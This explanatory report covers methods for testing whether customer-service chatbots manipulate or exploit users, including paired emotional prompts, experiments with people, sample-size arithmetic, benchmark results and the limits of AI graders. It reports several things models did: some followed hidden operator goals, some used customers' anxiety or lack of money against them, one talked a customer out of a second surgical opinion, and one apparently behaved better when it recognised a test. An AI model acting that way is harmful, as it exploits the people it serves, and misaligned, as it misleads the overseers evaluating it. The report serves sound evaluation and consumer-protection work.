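To judge whether a chatbot harmed a customer, a tester has to compare how she fared with how she would have fared at another shop, with an honest program or with no advice at all. The result depends on which comparison the tester chooses. People's opinions also change without manipulation, often for the better. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance what they want from a system, and asking later whether they approve of how they have changed. This judges the system by the users' own aims, although those aims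 can be harmful too.

Outsiders can rarely study incentive or intent, because doing so usually requires information about the model's training or internals. They can learn more about covertness and harm, using experiments that require only the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

### Detection: one question in two moods

A tester could check whether an airline's chatbot responds to customers' moods by sending it the same question twice, once with "I feel anxious about this" and once with "I feel calm about this". To check whether it responds to their values, she could replace a sentence about caring for the environment with one about caring for tradition.

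Adding an emotional sentence to a question must not change the question itself. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) used a language model to write one such sentence for each question, with instructions not to alter the numbers, names, difficulty or facts. It also tested the sentence in different positions for one set of questions, to check whether position mattered.

A chatbot's answers to the same message vary by chance, so the tester should send each version many times from fresh accounts. She can then give 100 replies, half from each version, to someone who hasn't seen the messages and ask which mood each reply was responding to. Someone guessing at random would get 60 or more right only about 3 percent of the time.

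A difference shows that the customer's mood affected the reply, which may be harmless or kind. Finding no difference is harder to interpret, because the airline could still score her mood without telling her and use the score in next week's emails. She might discover this only by using her legal right to see her data.

### Exploitation: whom the difference serves

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used paired messages to test whether models use a customer's difficulties against her. In one case, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without further instructions, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the operator (the business running the chatbot) told the model to promote the voucher, it gave her lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

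The researchers tested 15 models on 540 everyday decisions. They recorded which option each model recommended on its own, then made the other option the operator's goal. Each customer mentioned anxiety, lack of money, lack of knowledge or having nobody to ask, or stated the opposite. Two AI graders judged whether each reply used what the customer had said as a reason to accept the operator's option, decide at once or stop consulting others.

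A goal might make a model pushier with everyone. To measure whether it targets vulnerable customers, Jiang and colleagues calculated

τ = (v₁ − v₀) − (c₁ − c₀)

where v is the share of exploitative replies to vulnerable customers, c is the share for the matching customers, and 1 and 0 mean with and without the goal. If the goal raised the share from 5 to 25 percent for anxious customers and from 2 to 12 percent for calm ones, τ would be 10 points.

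Fourteen of the 15 models pursued the operator's goal, and 12 used users' distress or lack of money to do it. In the nine open models, τ was 10.4 points for lack of money and 6.7 for anxiety. In the newest Gemini model in the study, τ was 21.6 points for lack of money and 19.4 for anxiety. When the operator presented its goal as company policy, one model talked a customer out of a second opinion before spinal surgery.

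Two OpenAI models behaved much better. GPT-6.1 Sol pushed the operator's option in at most 2.1 percent of replies. GPT-5.4 mini pushed it in 31 percent, but the sales goal increased exploitation less for customers short of money than for customers with plenty. It advised one customer who was short of money not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell. Developers can therefore build models that sell things without exploiting people who are struggling.

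An outsider can't switch off the operator's goal in a live product, but she can have the test customer state an aim, such as getting as much money back as possible. If the chatbot then recommends the refund to calm customers and the voucher to anxious ones, she can conclude that it isn't serving the anxious customers' stated aim, even if she doesn't know why.

Proving that the operator caused it is much harder. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to distinguish pushes that came from an operator's goal from pushes that a model made by itself. They tested a detector trained only on open sales pressure on unfamiliar commercial models whose operator had told them to hide the goal. Given one push of each kind, it would have picked out the operator's 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Including hidden goals in its training raised this to 84 percent. Platforms could avoid having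 to infer operators' goals by requiring businesses to register their commercial goals.

The customers in this study were imaginary and sent only one message each. The study shows what models write when given instructions, but not whether real people would take the voucher.

### Manipulation: what people do afterwards

Since people may not notice that a chatbot has influenced them, a test for manipulation should measure their beliefs and choices. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden aims raised participants' odds of choosing an inferior option by a factor of five to eight. Participants still rated those chatbots as helpful. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), the chatbots swayed participants' choices even without instructions about which tactics to use.

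Outsiders could test a product in four steps:

1. Recruit people for a decision that has a better and a worse option, and ask each person what they want and what they currently believe.
2. Randomly assign them to the product, a chatbot with no commercial goal, or a page of balanced facts.
3. Record what they choose and what they believe about the options, both immediately and a few weeks later.
4. Explain the experiment and ask whether they approve of how the chatbot influenced them.

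Comparing the product with a chatbot that has no goal separates the effect of the product's steering from the effect of having a conversation. If the product's users more often choose the option that is worse by their own stated aims, good arguments probably don't explain the difference. The researchers should also check the product's messages for false claims and pressure, because bad advice can come from a mistake.

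Asking people whether they noticed anything is still useful as a separate measure. *AI Watchdog* (2026) records both whether people recognise a suspicious message and whether they choose the option it promotes, since someone can recognise a trick and still go along with it. The stakes in these tests have to be small. Google DeepMind used invented products and small bonuses, and explained the deception to participants afterwards.

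### How many trials are enough

If a chatbot gives no bad replies in 200 trials, as with Flourish's 200 goodbyes, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. When there are no bad replies, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. One bad reply in 200 raises it to about 2.4 percent. The trials also have to vary, because sending the same message 200 times reveals little about how the chatbot replies to other messages.

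Comparing two groups takes more data. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between the rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing 10 percent from 20 percent requires about 200 people or messages in each group, and distinguishing 10 percent from 15 percent requires about 680. A difference as small as 46 versus 49 percent would require more than 4,000 people in each group, and Google DeepMind's comparison on public policy had about 500. Consumer groups can therefore run useful paired-message tests for little money, but only large organisations can measure small effects on people.

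### What the benchmarks measure

A benchmark, or fixed set of test cases, is much cheaper than an experiment with people. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) and *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) grade chatbots' replies to prewritten prompts. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) and *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) use language models to play users in longer conversations.

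| Benchmark | What it tests | Models | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DarkBench | 660 prompts that invite six dark patterns | 14 | Dark patterns in 48% of replies, from 30% to 61% by model |
| INTIMA | 368 prompts about companionship | 4 | Replies that reinforced companionship were much more common than ones that set limits |
| CompanionBench | Emotional support over 20 turns, in Chinese and English | 28 | Most common failure was warm words in place of real support |
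| ImpactBench | 809 good and bad behaviours over six turns | 10 | Showed the good ones in 68.7% of tests, avoided the bad ones in 53.1% |

DarkBench's average combines very different behaviours. Models changed the meaning of text they were summarising or rephrasing in 79 percent of cases, but were sycophantic in only 13 percent. The average also includes writing harmful content on request, which doesn't manipulate the person who asked for it. All 14 models it tested are now old.

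In CompanionBench, the simulated user reveals deeper worries when the chatbot earns trust and withdraws if the chatbot lectures. Role-play companions ranked near the bottom. The benchmark can't show what a company would do with the worries users reveal, and a chatbot that is good at earning trust could also be good at exploiting it.

ImpactBench's simulated users try to make the model fail, so its results don't mean that chatbots behave badly in almost half of ordinary conversations. Google DeepMind found that simulated users can inflate measured rates of bad behavior. When told to manipulate people, Gemini used manipulative tactics in 64.5 percent of its messages to simulated users and 30.3 percent of its messages to real people.

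HumaneBench tests how models behave when instructed to disregard users' interests. The news site ForkLog reports that 15 models behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but 67 percent of them turned harmful after such an instruction. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept behaving acceptably. This matters for customer service, where the business writes the instructions and the customer never sees them.

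### How AI graders make mistakes

Language models grade the replies in all these benchmarks except possibly HumaneBench, whose grading ForkLog doesn't describe. These graders can favour models from their own family. In DarkBench, the Gemini grader judged Gemini models' bias towards their maker's products more leniently than the GPT and Claude graders did. Liu and colleagues therefore exclude graders from the same family as the chatbot being graded.

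Borderline cases are harder to grade. Google DeepMind's grader judged 95 percent of clear examples correctly but matched human labels on only 57 percent of a deliberately difficult set. People had trouble with these cases too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, experts' agreement with the AI grader was 0.15, and their agreement with ordinary people was slightly below zero.

Whether a reply uses a customer's emotions can also depend on what she has said. "This option will ease your worries" uses her anxiety if she has mentioned it, but is otherwise ordinary sales talk. When Jiang and colleagues kept replies the same but swapped what the customer had said, a detector given only the reply could do no better than chance, while one given both sides of the conversation was right 96 percent of the time. On the ordinary test, detectors trained for the task reached 83 percent,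 and general-purpose AI graders reached at most 62 percent.

Even 83 percent accuracy is inadequate when bad replies are rare. Suppose a grader checks 10,000 replies, of which 100 are exploitative, and is 83 percent accurate on both good and bad replies. It catches 83 of the exploitative replies but also flags about 1,680 harmless ones, so fewer than 5 percent of its flags are correct. A company can use such a grader to choose which replies people should read, but can't estimate the failure rate directly from its flags.

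Using several graders helps offset the quirks of any one grader. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reran INTIMA with three graders, and all three gave different answers in only about 1.6 percent of cases. But graders that learned from similar text may share blind spots, so agreement with human experts is more informative than agreement between models. In ImpactBench, most experts agreed with the AI grader in 83.3 percent of the cases they reviewed.

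### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did in Anthropic's blackmail scenario. Suppose a chatbot recognises 80 percent of test conversations and behaves perfectly in those. Only about 40 of 200 trials then show how it treats real users. If none of the 200 contains a bad reply, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7 percent. The limit would be about 1.5 percent if all 200 trials showed how it treats real users.

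Testers can make the chatbot less likely to recognise a test by starting from real customers' messages, with permission, and changing only the sentence under test. They should spread the messages over many accounts and days. The operator can compare the test results with a sample of ordinary conversations. If the chatbot does worse in ordinary use, the tests are too easy to recognise or too unlike what customers ask.

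Developers can also train on a published benchmark. Kran and colleagues suggest using DarkBench to train dark patterns out of models. This could improve the models, but their DarkBench scores would no longer be independent evidence of the improvement. A regulator should therefore keep some test cases secret and replace them regularly.

### Who can see what

| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
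| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | Their own conversations | Replies to other people, and the operator's instructions |
| Employers that provide a chatbot to staff | Their own instructions, and logs where privacy law allows | The rewards used in training |
| Regulators | Complaints, their own tests, and records they have the power to demand | The model's internals, unless the developer cooperates |
| Developers | Training data, rewards and internals | What users do after the conversation |

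Users can save a suspicious conversation and ask the question again in a different mood, but one pair of replies is weak evidence. A consumer group could collect such conversations from many people, or run the paired tests itself. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a browser extension could screen each reply as a customer receives it.

An employer can test a chatbot on its staff's typical questions before buying it. If the employer has access to the logs, it can check whether people who mention stress get different advice, although it would then be reading employees' emotions itself. An outside auditor could run this check and give the employer only the totals.

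The developer is best placed to assess incentive because it knows whether it rewarded the model for sales, ratings or time spent. It can also investigate intent by changing what earns a reward and observing how the model adapts, or by examining the model's internal emotion vectors. Independent researchers can do much of this with open models, but their results may not apply to a commercial product with different training and private instructions.

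Regulators can use paired messages to show that a chatbot treats anxious customers worse, but they need the operator's instructions and the developer's training records to find out who is responsible. Operators change their instructions and developers update their models, so both should keep dated copies. An investigator could then reconstruct the chatbot as it was on the day a customer complained.
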